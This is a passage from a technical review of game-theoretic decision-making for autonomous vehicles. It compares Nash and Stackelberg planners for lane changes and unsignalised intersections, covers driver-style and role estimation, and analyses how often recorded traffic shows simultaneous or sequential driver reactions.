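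The size of the error in $q_2$ is a poor predictor of the damage. Between −3 and 1, each unit of aggressiveness shortens the gap the follower will keep by a third of a second. Between 1 and 2 the follower crosses the threshold, and the gap drops from 1.67 seconds to the minimum, where it stays between 2 and 3. The damage also depends on the leader's own style. With these numbers, a wrong guess leads to the wrong action only for leaders from −2 to 0. Leaders at 1 or above change lane in front of either follower, and the most conservative leader stays in its lane with either.

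### Five cases, two lanes

The full simulation adds limits on speed, acceleration, jerk and distance. Liu and colleagues compared five cases:

| Case | What the leader takes the follower for | What the follower takes the leader for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its true style | Its true style |
| 2 | Most aggressive | Its true style |
| 3 | Most conservative | Its true style |
| 4 | Its true style | Most aggressive |
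| 5 | Its true style | Most conservative |

They ran each case with all 49 combinations of seven styles for each car, in two scenes. In one the leader moves from a lane at 60 km/h to a slower one at 40, and in the other to a faster one at 80. At the start it is one second ahead of the follower, and car A is three seconds ahead of the follower. Fuel use is the squared acceleration added up over the run, and discomfort is the squared jerk. The paper's tables rank the cases without giving values. Each entry below gives the best case and then the worst:

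| Scene and measure | Leader | Follower | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower lane: fuel | 2, 1 | 4, 5 | 2, 1 |
| Slower lane: discomfort | 2, 1 | 5, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Slower lane: smallest gap | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Slower lane: success | | | 3, 2 |
| Faster lane: fuel | 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 5, 2 |
| Faster lane: discomfort | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 5, 2 |
| Faster lane: smallest gap | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Faster lane: success | | | 3, 5 |

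Case 3, where the leader assumes every follower is conservative, has both the smallest gaps and the most completed lane changes. This agrees with the small example, in which such a leader cuts in and is left with a smaller margin. In one run, though, the leader started to move over at about 3 seconds, gave up because its new plan no longer allowed a safe lane change, and succeeded on a second attempt at about 5 seconds.

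In case 2 the leader expects every follower to close the gap. When the lane change is toward the slower lane, the leader mostly stays in its current lane, and the pair uses the least fuel, has the smoothest ride and keeps the largest gaps, all by statistically significant margins. The other four cases do not differ significantly from one another in this scene, so it means little that the full-knowledge case uses the most fuel.

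When the leader moves to the faster lane, the same false belief again gives the largest gaps, but also the highest fuel use and discomfort. Liu and colleagues attribute this to failed attempts, in which the leader speeds up and slows down without changing lanes. The pair's fuel use and discomfort are lowest in case 5, which also has the fewest completed lane changes. They attribute the low success rate to the leader's cautious attitude. But case 5 has the same mix of leaders as every other case, and only the follower believes them to be conservative. A likelier reason is that the follower doesn't expect them to move over and so leaves no room.

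Full knowledge is not the best case for the pair on any measure, which Liu and colleagues find interesting. This seems a weak argument against sharing information, because fuel, comfort and distance all tend to improve when a lane change doesn't happen, and a car that never changes lane would score well on all three. Liu and colleagues also observe that the best case for the pair is the best case for whichever car is in the faster lane, which holds in their tables for fuel, discomfort and distance in both scenes.

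In cases 2 to 5, one car also assumes an extreme driving style for the other, whatever its true style, and never revises that assumption during the run. In case 3, the leader still assumes the follower is as conservative as possible even after the follower accelerates into the gap. A real planner could use that acceleration to update its estimate of the follower's style.

### Estimating the driver during the encounter

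*A Game Theoretic Model Predictive Controller With Aggressiveness Estimation* (2019) builds this kind of learning into a Stackelberg planner for mandatory lane changes. The car signals with its indicator, solves a game with each car it might move in front of, and picks one of them. It estimates that driver's aggressiveness from how the chosen car reacts, and times the lane change accordingly. The planner completed its lane changes safely among both simulated and human-driven cars.

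The indicator matters because it gives the other driver something to react to, and without a reaction the planner can learn little about them. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) extends this idea by adding a reward for actions that reveal the other driver's type. Across 50 runs per setting in the driving simulator CARLA, merging took longer and failed more often without this reward, probably because the planner's estimate of the other driver was less accurate.

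Deng and colleagues measured how much it helps to identify the other driver's style. They estimate aggressiveness by comparing a driver's response with the risk, which is the time gap to the car in front. The response is where the car's predicted distance over the next few seconds falls between the least and the most it could cover. If it could cover between 60 and 80 metres and will probably cover 75, the response is 0.75. A driver who responds strongly at a short time gap counts as aggressive. The planner then weighs its payoffs over the likely range of the estimate. This is a Bayesian Nash game, but it needs the same information about the other driver as a Stackelberg game.

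The test used simulated followers fitted to recorded cut-ins on German motorways. The average desired gap was 1.17 seconds for conservative followers, 0.70 for normal ones and 0.41 for aggressive ones. In 120 scenes with each type, the planner that identified the follower's driving style had no collisions. A version that treated every follower as a normal driver collided in 3 scenes with conservative followers, 8 with normal ones and 13 with aggressive ones. Its lane-change completion rate was also 2 to 2.5 percentage points lower.

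The 8 collisions with normal followers occurred even though the fixed assumption was correct for those drivers. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than identifying the type correctly, perhaps from tracking differences between drivers of the same type. The 5 extra collisions with aggressive followers better indicate the effect of misjudging the type.

In individual runs, the planner corrected, or nearly corrected, both kinds of error. When a follower turned conservative, the estimate fell from about 0.4 to 0.25, and the planner began its lane change a second earlier than the version without identification. In another run, the follower accelerated after the car had started to move over, and the car turned back about two seconds later, when the follower was 10 metres away.

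Cui, Fang and colleagues study intersections in *A Game-based Framework for Cooperative Driving at Mixed Un-signalized Intersections*. They treat all the connected AVs as one leader and each human driver as a follower. They adjust the weights in the human driver's reward function during the encounter, using a method they call a twin game, and compare it with a version that keeps the initial weights. They report that the method keeps traffic safe and efficient. They tested it with three human drivers of different styles, each of whom met three AVs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mandatory lane-changing decision and control method based on game theory*, also tested their planner with three drivers and call the study preliminary. Three drivers are enough to show that a planner runs with a human in the loop, but too few to show how often it misjudges drivers.

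### Estimating who leads

A planner can also estimate the other driver's role. One line of work, which includes a 2022 controller for forced merges, changes how the follower chooses in the usual Stackelberg game. The follower picks the action with the best worst case over everything the leader might do, instead of waiting to see what the leader does. In practice, this means yielding. The leader assumes that the follower will choose this way, and goes first. The role is then effectively an intention to go first or give way, which the planner can infer from the other car's movements.

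The planner uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether the other car is leading or following. It predicts the car's next position and speed for each role, and the role whose prediction is closer gains probability. In an invented example, the predicted speed is 10.2 metres per second for a leader and 9.8 for a follower, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the observed speed is 10.1. That observation is about 2.7 times as likely if the other car is leading. If the planner starts from even odds, the probability that the other car is leading rises to 73%, and a second observation of the same kind raises it to 88%.

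The 2022 controller assumes that the other driver keeps one role throughout. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, drop that assumption. In their model a human driver watches the AV, forms a belief about its role and may switch to the complementary one. The AV includes this in its planning, so it can choose a path that makes the human more likely to give way. They simulated a crossing where both cars start about 20 metres from the meeting point at around 4 metres per second, with 1,000 runs per setting. When the AV simply played the follower to a human leader, it never reached the crossing line first. The persuading planner did much better, depending on how well it judged the human's willingness to switch roles:

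| Human's starting role | Real probability of switching | Probability the AV assumes | AV first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 0.30 | 1.00 | 96.6% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

No collisions occurred in any setting. Overestimating the human's willingness to switch from leader to follower did the AV little harm, but a slight underestimate made it wait every time the human started as leader. He and colleagues attribute this sudden change to the planner's safety rule, which allows at most a 2% chance of coming too close. If the AV estimates a 5% chance that the human will not switch, continuing the lane change would break the rule.

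This makes the result less encouraging than the top row suggests. Few real drivers are 98% certain to give way, and an AV with a well-calibrated estimate of 70%, for example, would presumably hardly ever try to persuade anyone, so the planner is persuasive mainly when it is overconfident. The lack of collisions under overconfidence is only partly reassuring, because the simulated human follows the same leader-follower model that the AV uses to predict it. He et al. leave tests with people to future work.

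### What the estimate cannot correct

All these methods adjust a number inside a game whose players, actions and cost terms the designer fixed in advance. If the real driver differs from the model in some other way, the estimator still returns the value that best fits the observed movements, even if that fit is poor.

Yoo and Langari raise a version of this problem in discussing an earlier merging game. The other car may not act as the solution predicts, because its driver may be weighing factors that the first car cannot take into account. A driver who speeds up to reach an exit looks aggressive. Classifying the driver as aggressive may correctly predict the next second but not the response to a car moving in ahead, since a driver who needs the exit might brake and slip in behind.

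Inattention is even harder to judge. Yoo and Langari treat it as a lasting disposition and suggest that it can look like aggressiveness without a purpose. Both an inattentive and an aggressive driver may fail to make room for a car with its indicator on. But the aggressive driver has seen the car and will probably avoid a crash, whereas the inattentive one may not react at all. If the leader rates both as equally aggressive, it will wrongly assume that the inattentive driver is choosing a best response to its moves.

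The list of actions also limits which drivers the game can describe. In the game of Liu and colleagues, the follower can choose only its acceleration, so no value of $q$ describes a driver who makes room by changing lane. The leader is also always the car that wants to move over. If the driver behind believes they have the right of way and expects the other car to wait, the planner can represent this only as a high $q$. Inferring roles helps with that mistake, but it still assigns every driver one of two ways of reasoning.

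A planner can partly guard against a wrong estimate of driving style by not relying on that estimate alone. The lane-change planner of Zhang, Kulcsár and colleagues returns to its own lane when the other driver doesn't react as a rational follower would. It can do this without identifying why the prediction failed, but it must detect the failure while there is still room to go back.

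## Two cars at an intersection without signals, in simulation and with model cars

A car that misjudges its neighbour during a lane change can often go back to its own lane. At an intersection it can only brake, and if it brakes too late, it stops in the other car's path. It is also less obvious which car should lead when two cars reach an intersection without lights or signs at the same moment, because neither car starts the interaction as a car changing lanes does.

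Bateman, Xin, Tseng and Liu compared the safety, travel efficiency and computing time of Nash and Stackelberg planners at intersections without signals in *Nash or Stackelberg?* (2024). According to Kataria and colleagues' summary of the results, Nash games that include all the cars may be more robust than games between pairs of cars when somebody breaks the traffic rules, but they take more computing as the number of cars grows. The master's thesis *Nash, Stackelberg and hybrid games* uses the same three measures and develops a hybrid of the two models.

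### Two ways to find a Nash equilibrium

A preliminary simulation in 2023 ran 1,000 two-car games for each of twelve pairings of planners. The planner under test was a Stackelberg leader, a Nash planner that lets the modelled cars switch to their best responses until neither can do better by changing, or a Nash planner that minimises the potential. Each was tested in 4,000 games. The cars came within 5 metres of each other in 322 of the leader's games, 107 of the best-response planner's and 281 of the potential-minimising planner's.

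These counts are weak evidence. The code still needed checking for errors, and a gap of less than 5 metres is not necessarily a collision. Some opponents held their speed whatever happened, and others also assumed they were the leader, so role conflict probably caused an unknown share of the leader's 322 close calls.

In their work on potential games for driving, Liu and colleagues found the opposite order for the two Nash planners. They simulated 5,000 intersection crossings in which an AV met four other cars, with random starting positions and a desired speed of 5 metres per second. The other cars played the equilibrium, held their speed or picked a random acceleration at every step.

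| Other cars | Collisions, best responses | Collisions, lowest potential | AV's mean speed, best responses (m/s) | AV's mean speed, lowest potential (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 4.18 | 3.93 |
| Hold their speed | 61 | 0 | 3.70 | 3.21 |
| Accelerate at random | 106 | 14 | 3.58 | 3.09 |

They attribute the difference to the choice of equilibrium. Best responses may settle on any equilibrium, while minimising the potential finds the one with the lowest combined value. An equilibrium in which the AV goes and another car brakes is dangerous if that car holds its speed instead. Part of the safety may come from caution, since the AV that minimised the potential drove 13% more slowly among the cars that held their speed. These results record actual collisions, so they deserve more weight than the 2023 counts.

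The same paper compares the potential game with two methods that use no game. Among cars that held their speed, an AV trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation) collided in 2,403 of the 5,000 crossings. An AV with a control barrier function, a rule meant to keep it out of unsafe states, collided in 2,229. A potential-game AV had no collisions. The comparison is slightly unfair to both alternatives. The learning AV had trained only among cars that reacted to it. The barrier-function AV was moving at an average of 0.72 metres per second when it collided, so in many cases another car probably drove into it when it had almost stopped.

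### Pairs of cars, or all of them at once

If each road user can go or yield, a game among $N$ of them has $2^N$ combinations of actions. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a busy intersection with 26 road users, which makes about 67 million combinations. Many planners therefore split the problem into pairwise games between the AV and each other road user, and then take the most cautious of the resulting decisions. In this example, that means 25 games with four combinations each.

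Pairwise games can make an AV wait unnecessarily. In one example, the AV and another car approach an intersection while a pedestrian crosses in front of the other car. The other car arrived first, so in a pairwise game the AV yields to it, even though that car will be waiting a few seconds for the pedestrian. A three-player game accounts for this delay, so the AV goes.

Pairwise games can also leave every car waiting. Suppose four cars arrive together from four directions, all going straight on, and in each pair with crossing paths the car on the right has priority. Every car has another on its right, so it yields in one of its games. Each car follows the most cautious decision from its games, so all four wait. In a four-player Nash game, this would not be an equilibrium, because any one car could safely go while the other three waited.

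Whether pairwise roles can form a circle, with every car following another, depends on the rule that assigns them. If the rule ranks the cars by a single number, such as arrival time, one car is always first. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) defines a leader and a follower in every pair, and the leader can choose more aggressive actions than the follower. Each car considers all its pairwise roles together when it decides. In several simulated cases, all the cars crossed without collisions or deadlock.

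Liu and colleagues propose a hierarchical game as a compromise. The AV first includes the road users whose paths cross its own, then those whose paths cross theirs, and so on up to the number of players its computer can handle. It treats people or cars that move in parallel, such as pedestrians on one crossing, as a single player. At the busy intersection, this leaves four players and 16 combinations. If two groups affect the AV but not each other, it can also solve a separate game for each and take the more cautious answer.

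They tested the method in individual scenes with up to ten vehicles, and each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. They also prove that the AV's decision is safe, assuming the payoffs always make the Nash decision safe. The example with the pedestrian depends heavily on that assumption. The AV drives in front of a car with priority because it predicts that the car will wait, and it would be in danger if the driver hadn't seen the pedestrian.

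The results of Bateman and his co-authors suggest that pairwise games are the less safe choice when drivers break the rules, even though such games take the most cautious answer. *Autonomous Driving Decision Algorithm for Complex Multi-vehicle* also reports that its method improves both safety and traffic flow compared with pairwise games. The method first orders all the cars, then has each AV play a local game that accounts for indirect effects. The tests used difficult simulated encounters at a four-way intersection and people in a driving simulator.

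### From the simulation to model cars

Kataria and colleagues note that researchers had tested potential-game methods, including the game-projection method of Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), mainly in numerical simulation. Kataria and colleagues ran their own two controllers first in simulation and then on the QCar 2, a one-tenth-scale car with an onboard computer, depth camera, laser scanner and wheel sensors. Two cars drive along fixed straight paths that cross, and each controller can change only its car's acceleration.

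Their Nash controller minimises a potential made up of both cars' speed and acceleration terms and one proximity penalty for the pair:

$$F = \sum_{i}\big(J_{\text{speed},i} + J_{\text{effort},i}\big) + \sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} J_{\text{collision},ij}$$

The printed formula leaves out the three weights that scale these terms in the cars' cost functions. Minimising it gives an equilibrium of the game with equal weights, which is not necessarily an equilibrium of the intended game. The published algorithm refers to the same formula, but the code on the cars may include the weights.

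The controller computes $F$ for every pair of accelerations from its own list and the other car's, and keeps its own acceleration from the pair with the lowest $F$. The Stackelberg controller searches the same lists for the leader's best choice, and the car then carries out either the leader's or the follower's part of the solution. The experimenters choose which part with a switch, so the cars do not work out their roles themselves.

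In the table, the gap is the smallest distance between the cars' centres, and the speed is the ego car's average over the run:

| Test | Gap in simulation (m) | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Outcome in simulation | Outcome with model cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal start | 2.804 | 0.151 | Both stop | Both stop |
| Nash, unequal start | 2.287 | 0.400 | One passes first | One passes first |
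| Leader and follower, equal start | 1.262 | 0.375 | Leader passes first | Leader passes first |
| Leader and follower, follower has the advantage | 1.262 | 0.199 | Role and predicted cost decide | Role and position decide |
| Two leaders | 0.023 | 0.375 | Other car yields, according to the paper | Collision |
| Two followers | not run | not run | not run | Both stop |
| Nash, other car holds its speed | 2.287 | 0.132 | Ego car yields | Ego car yields |
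| Leader, other car holds its speed | 1.262 | 0.199 | Ego car yields | Ego car yields |
| Nash, other car brakes | 2.386 | 0.124 | Ego car changes its decision | Ego car stays stopped |
| Follower, other car brakes | 1.268 | 0.199 | Ego car yields | Ego car stays stopped |
| Leader, other car brakes | not run | not run | not run | Ego car proceeds |

The group averaged 100 repetitions of each simulated test. The simulation has fixed starting conditions and no sensing errors, so the repetitions should differ only in computing time, and each row of the table effectively describes one encounter. For the model cars, the group published computing times and a description of each outcome, but no gaps or speeds.

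When the two cars agreed on their roles, they crossed in a clear order, but the leader didn't always go first. In the simulation where the follower had the advantage, the leader started from rest and the follower was already moving at 0.3 metres per second. The leader's average speed and the smallest gap between the cars were the same as in the test where a leader yielded to a car that held its speed, so the leader most likely yielded here too. A Stackelberg leader commits to an action first, and if every way of going ahead is heavily penalised, it commits to waiting.

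In the braking tests, after the other model car slowed down, the ego car moved ahead only when it was the leader. Under Nash control and as a follower, it stayed where it was, even though the way ahead was becoming free. If a leader stopped for some other reason while its follower waited for it, both cars could presumably stand still for a long time.

In the simulations where one car passed ahead of the other, the gap was about 2.3 metres under Nash control and 1.3 metres under Stackelberg control. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, which is puzzling because both controllers are supposed to use the same costs, so neither should favour a larger gap. If the code follows the printed potential, the missing weights could be part of the explanation.

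On the model cars, the controllers had 10 milliseconds to make each decision, and the slowest decision took 0.76 milliseconds. The Stackelberg controller was on average six to eight times slower than the Nash controller, but with two cars and a short list of accelerations, that difference doesn't matter in practice.

### Why two equal cars both stop

In the Nash test with equal starts, the simulated cars rolled towards the intersection and then stopped permanently. They were 2.80 metres apart, so if their paths cross at right angles, each stopped about 2 metres short of the centre. Kataria and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the costs. Their printed algorithm suggests a more specific mechanism, though the paper does not state it.

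Take a crossing with equal cars. A car loses nothing if it passes first, 4 if it lets the other through, 5 if both wait and 100 if they crash. The potential is then:

| | Other car yields | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car yields** | 9 | 4 |
| **Own car goes** | 4 | 100 |

The two equilibria tie for the lowest potential. Suppose yielding comes first in each car's list of actions. The controller first tries both cars yielding and stores yielding with a value of 9. It then tries yielding while the other car goes, which lowers the stored value to 4. Going while the other car yields also has a value of 4, but the algorithm replaces the stored action only when the new value is strictly lower, so the car keeps yielding.

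The other car runs the same code, with its own actions in the outer loop, and also yields. Each car predicts that the other will go. The outcome is the top left cell of the table, which is not an equilibrium. At the next step the cars are still in identical positions, so both yield again.

If going came first in the list, both controllers would store going, and the cars would crash. Whether two equal cars stall or collide could therefore depend on how a programmer ordered the list, and the paper doesn't give the order. No fixed rule that gives the same action to two cars in the same situation can produce either equilibrium here, because both equilibria require the cars to act differently.

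The controllers need some way to distinguish the two cars. For example, if both controllers searched car 1's actions first, both would find the pair of actions in which car 1 yields and car 2 goes. This convention, similar to the one Liniger and Lygeros use for racing cars, works only if both controllers agree on which car is car 1.

Randomness could also break the tie between identical cars. Liu and colleagues include a small random term in their intersection costs to stop such cars from getting stuck. The term has to differ between a car's options, because adding the same number to all of them would leave their ranking unchanged. If each car then breaks the tie independently and with even odds, both yield a quarter of the time, both go a quarter of the time, and one goes while the other yields half the time. Frequent replanning makes the mismatches more tolerable, since a small lead for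 one car may be enough to settle the next decision.

The tie-break can't fully explain why the model cars also stopped. Each works from its own noisy estimate of where both cars are, so an exact tie would be rare. Waiting may have been the optimal plan for both. The controller plans only 1.5 seconds ahead, and in that time a car at 0.4 metres per second covers 60 centimetres. The model cars started a metre from the intersection. A plan that short includes the penalty for accelerating towards the other car but little of the benefit of having crossed. If that is the reason, a longer planning horizon would help more than a better tie-break.

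### Two leaders that the paper calls safe

The paper reports that the test with two leaders was safe in simulation, where the other car yielded despite the conflicting roles, but that the model cars collided. It attributes the collision to noisy estimates of position and speed, and concludes that safety in simulation does not necessarily carry over to hardware.

The paper's own table contradicts the first half of this claim. The smallest distance between the centres of the two simulated cars was 2.3 centimetres. The paper doesn't give the size of the cars, but a one-tenth-scale model of an ordinary car is more than 40 centimetres long and almost 20 wide, so the two cars would have occupied nearly the same space. The simulated cars evidently passed through each other, and the other car stopped too late to prevent this.

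So the simulation had in effect already predicted the crash, and a check for overlapping car bodies would have revealed it before the test with model cars. Sensing errors may well have influenced the details of that test, and allowing for them is sensible advice, but the disagreement about roles was enough to cause a collision without any sensing error.

Replanning doesn't resolve the conflict between the two leaders, even though a leader did yield in simulation to a car that held its speed. That car was already moving at 0.4 metres per second while the leader started from rest, so going first would have been a bad option for the leader whatever the other car did. Two leaders that start side by side have no such difference to separate them. At every step, each wrongly predicts that the other will brake from then on, and the prediction looks no worse at the next step until the cars are too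 close to stop.

### Who decides which car leads

A simple rule can assign the roles using quantities the cars can measure. In the 2023 simulation, the car that started closer to the intersection was the leader. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) gives the lead to the car with the smaller value of a quantity abbreviated TCP, presumably its time to the conflict point. Such rules are least reliable when two cars are almost equally close, which is when the cars most need them. Small measurement errors can then lead each car to conclude that it is the closer one and act as the leader.

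Cars that communicate can avoid this by agreeing on one answer. GameOpt, a method for connected cars, first runs an auction to set their priority, according to the University of Maryland's *New GAMEOPT framework will help future autonomous vehicles safely navigate unsignalized intersections*.

A central computer could also look for the planning order with the lowest total cost across all vehicles. *Who Plays First?* presents a method for this, Branch and Play. For any given order, the vehicles plan one after another, each avoiding only those earlier in the order. Trying every order soon becomes impractical, because four vehicles have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320.

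Branch and Play saves work by starting with incomplete orders, which fix only the first few places. The remaining vehicles either avoid only those with a place or ignore everyone. Both versions leave out some of the cost of avoiding collisions, so the total cost can't be higher than that of any complete order that begins the same way. If it is already higher than the total for a complete order found earlier, the computer can discard every order that begins that way. If two vehicles without a place have paths that don't collide anyway, their relative order makes no difference, and the computer needs to try only one of the two orders.

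The method provably finds the best order if the computer can calculate each vehicle's best path exactly. The tests used a fast path planner that finds paths small changes cannot improve, but these may not be the best paths, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. The main test simulated aircraft on collision courses, with 100 random starts for each number of aircraft. A run timed out if the last aircraft took more than 55 seconds to arrive.

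| Order of play | Mean total cost, 4 aircraft | Timeouts, 4 aircraft | Mean total cost, 6 aircraft | Timeouts, 6 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and Play | 1.04 | 0% | 2.00 | 2% |
| First come, first served | 1.24 | 1% | 2.43 | 9% |
| Random | 1.19 | 0% | 2.55 | 20% |
| None (Nash) | 3.61 | 36% | 8.73 | 96% |

The best order lowers the cost by 16% to 18% compared with first come, first served. With four aircraft, even a random order has only a third of the cost of Nash play, which has no agreed order. This suggests that agreeing on some order matters more than finding the best one, at least with few vehicles. However, the Nash aircraft used an approximate solver, which may explain part of their poor result.

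The Princeton team also ran the method on four one-tenth-scale trucks, as a demonstration without a comparison. At a roundabout, the computer made one truck give way to two others that were about to enter. This broke the usual traffic rules, but otherwise both would have had to wait for it. A fleet with a single owner can work like this. On a public road, the central computer would need every driver's objective function, and drivers would have to accept an order that sometimes overrides their right of way.

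### Costs that make the roles matter less

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, study role conflict between cars that cannot agree in advance which one leads. They argue that if the cars cannot negotiate, the designer should choose rewards that give the same equilibrium whichever car leads.

They simulated a lane change on a highway with two cars side by side. The car on the left tries to move over ahead of the other, which prefers to continue rather than make room. They varied the starting positions by up to 6.9 metres and counted every failed run, including collisions, as taking 10 seconds.

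| What the cars assume | Average time (s) |
|---|---|
| Both lead | 9.89 |
| Both agree that the lane-changing car leads | 6.25 |
| Both agree that the other car leads | 4.87 |
| Both follow | 10.00 |

Almost every run with two leaders failed, as did every run with two followers. Even when the cars agreed on which one led, they could still collide if the lane-changing car was the leader but started behind the other and tried to merge ahead of it.

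Their remedy is altruism. Each car has a coefficient $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and replaces its own reward $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = (1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i\,r_j$$

where $j$ is the other car. Suppose each car gets 1 from the outcome it prefers and 0 from the one the other prefers. A car then insists on its own preference if $\alpha_i$ is below 0.5 and gives way if it is above. The cars are in conflict if both coefficients are below 0.5 or both are above, which covers half of all possible pairs of coefficients. Geary and colleagues call this share the Area of Conflict. Social value orientation, which weights the two rewards by an angle, gives the same 50%.

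They then propose augmented altruism, in which a car cares about the other's altruistic reward $r_j^*$ instead of its plain reward $r_j$. The two equations now depend on each other, and solving them together gives

$$r_i^* = \frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,r_j}{1-\alpha_i\alpha_j}$$

The Area of Conflict falls from 50% to 38.6%, which they present as the main advantage of the method.

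Augmented altruism reduces the total by eliminating the cases in which both cars give way, but it raises the share in which both insist from 25% to 38.6%. The paper doesn't mention this increase, which follows from the formula. With the same rewards as before, car $i$ insists whenever $1-\alpha_i$ is greater than $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)$. If both coefficients are 0.6, the two sides are 0.4 and 0.24, so both cars insist, whereas under plain altruism both would have given way. Two cars with the same coefficient always both insist unless they are completely altruistic. A designer who considers a crash worse than both cars stopping might well prefer plain altruism.

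Geary and colleagues also tested eleven people, who drove a simulated car with the arrow keys. Participants either tried to change lanes or kept their lane while an AV moved over. They were told to drive as if in a rush or considerately, and the AV behaved aggressively or passively. When the participant and the AV were both selfish, they crashed. Considerate participants consistently let the AV go ahead.

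In a last round of four runs each, the researchers told participants that the AV would be more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, than they had been, but it drove in the same passive way every time. Participants who expected a more aggressive car merged behind it, and those who expected a less aggressive one merged ahead. Geary and colleagues take this as support for augmented altruism, because the participants' choices depended on the other car's supposed coefficient as well as their own. But a completely selfish driver would also merge behind a car that seemed unlikely to make room. The experiment shows that people choose their role according to what they expect of the other driver, as an ordinary Stackelberg follower also does.

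## Who moves first in recorded traffic

The timing of drivers' speed changes should show whether they decide at the same moment, as Nash planners assume, or one after the other, as Stackelberg planners assume. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for both patterns in six datasets of recorded vehicle movements. Two of these, INTERACTION and highD, were also used in the tests of lane-change planners discussed earlier. Drones recorded inD at German intersections and rounD at German roundabouts, while sensor-equipped cars recorded Waymo Open Motion and nuPlan, mostly in cities.

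### Dating a change of behaviour

The method first finds pairs of vehicles that will soon need the same piece of road at the same time. In a following event, one car drives behind the other in its lane. In a merging event, one moves towards the other's lane. In a conflicting event, their paths cross or converge from different directions. Merging and conflicting pairs count only if both vehicles reach the shared area within a second of each other.

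Two cars can come close without either driver doing anything about it, so Li and colleagues keep a pair only if at least one car clearly departs from a steady speed. Each vehicle gets a score

$$z_i = \frac{d_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + 0.5}$$

where $d_i$ is the median difference, in metres per second, between its speed during the encounter and its speed at the start. The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ describe the same difference at times when the vehicle has no possible conflict with anybody. The pair counts if either score is above 2. For example, a driver with a $\mu_i$ of 0.4 and a $\sigma_i$ of 0.3 has to deviate by more than 2 metres per second. This leaves 11,879 events, and it leaves out encounters that both drivers settle with very small adjustments.

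To find when a car changes its speed, Li and colleagues compare the speed with a reference that follows the lane and slows down for bends and stop lines. A change begins when the speed moves more than 0.3 metres per second away from the reference and stays there for at least 400 milliseconds. An event is concurrent if all the changes by the two cars fall within 400 milliseconds, and sequential if they are further apart. If only one car changes its speed, the event is one-sided.

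The time the method records for a driver's action depends on how hard the driver acts. If two drivers react at the same moment, one braking at 3 metres per second squared and the other easing off at 0.3, the first passes the threshold after 0.1 seconds and the second after a full second, so the method classifies the event as sequential. The event would count as concurrent under a wider tolerance, but Li and colleagues give results for only one tolerance. The method also ignores steering when it records these times. If a driver moves over at a steady speed and the car behind brakes, the event counts as one-sided, although it is close to a textbook Stackelberg game.

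Some of this is hard to avoid because recorded traffic often has no clear event from which to start timing a driver's response (*Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, 2023).

### An almost even split

The ranges below show the lowest and highest values across the datasets. The overall figures, which Li and colleagues did not calculate, are averages of the published percentages, weighted by the number of events in each dataset.

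| Type | Events | Concurrent, range | Concurrent, overall | Sequential, range | Sequential, overall | Stable order among sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 6,313 | 45–52% | 50% | 41–55% | 43% | 80–100% |
| Merging | 3,296 | 44–59% | 54% | 34–48% | 40% | 81–97% |
| Conflicting | 2,270 | 34–55% | 43% | 34–53% | 47% | 83–96% |

One-sided events make up at most 13% of any group. The mix of conflicting events varies most between datasets. At the roundabouts in rounD, 34% were concurrent and 53% sequential, while in nuPlan the shares were 55% and 34%. The rule that cars entering a roundabout give way may explain part of this difference, as may differences in how the two datasets were recorded.

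Some groups are very small. The inD set has only 12 following events, and its published percentages fit 5 concurrent and 6 sequential events out of 11, so one event seems to have been dropped between the paper's tables. The order was stable in all 6 sequential events. This group accounts for both the 100% in the table and the 55% at the top of the sequential range. Without it, the highest values would be 98% and 53%. Waymo has almost half of all events and the lowest share of stable orders for every type, between 80% and 83%.

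The definition of "stable" is also loose, since it allows the order to reverse once. The typical event lasts only 2.2 to 3.5 seconds, which leaves little time for a second reversal. The figures are decent evidence that an order lasts as long as a planner looks ahead, but weak evidence that the roles last longer.

Overall, about 50% of the events were concurrent and 37% had a stable order. In the rest, either the order alternated or fewer than two cars changed speed. A planner that always plays Nash would therefore match the timing of about half of these encounters, and one that always plays Stackelberg would match just over a third.

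Knowing the road layout helps little in predicting which pattern an interaction will follow. Hu and colleagues describe frameworks that choose the game by the layout and the kinds of road users involved. The datasets and types form 17 groups, and no pattern accounts for more than 59% of events in any group. A planner given the group that always assumed its more common pattern would be wrong at least four times in ten.

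A wrong assumption about timing doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. At the unmarked crossing, both Stackelberg solutions are also Nash equilibria. In the 100 recorded merges of Zhang, Han and Grammatico, the fixed Nash and Stackelberg planners differed by one collision. Li and colleagues measured timing but didn't test any planners, so their results don't show how much a fixed game reduces safety or speed. The interactions were also mostly between people, and an AV that reacts faster, or that people treat differently, may produce other patterns.

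### Whether the second car responds

A Stackelberg game requires one car to change first and the other to respond to it. Li and colleagues therefore take one car as the source and check whether the other, the target, makes a new and sustained speed change within 2 seconds. The change has to exceed 0.3 metres per second and stand out from the target's earlier fluctuations. Averaged over the six datasets, 41% of the assessable pairs showed a response, ranging from 27% in Waymo to 48% in highD.

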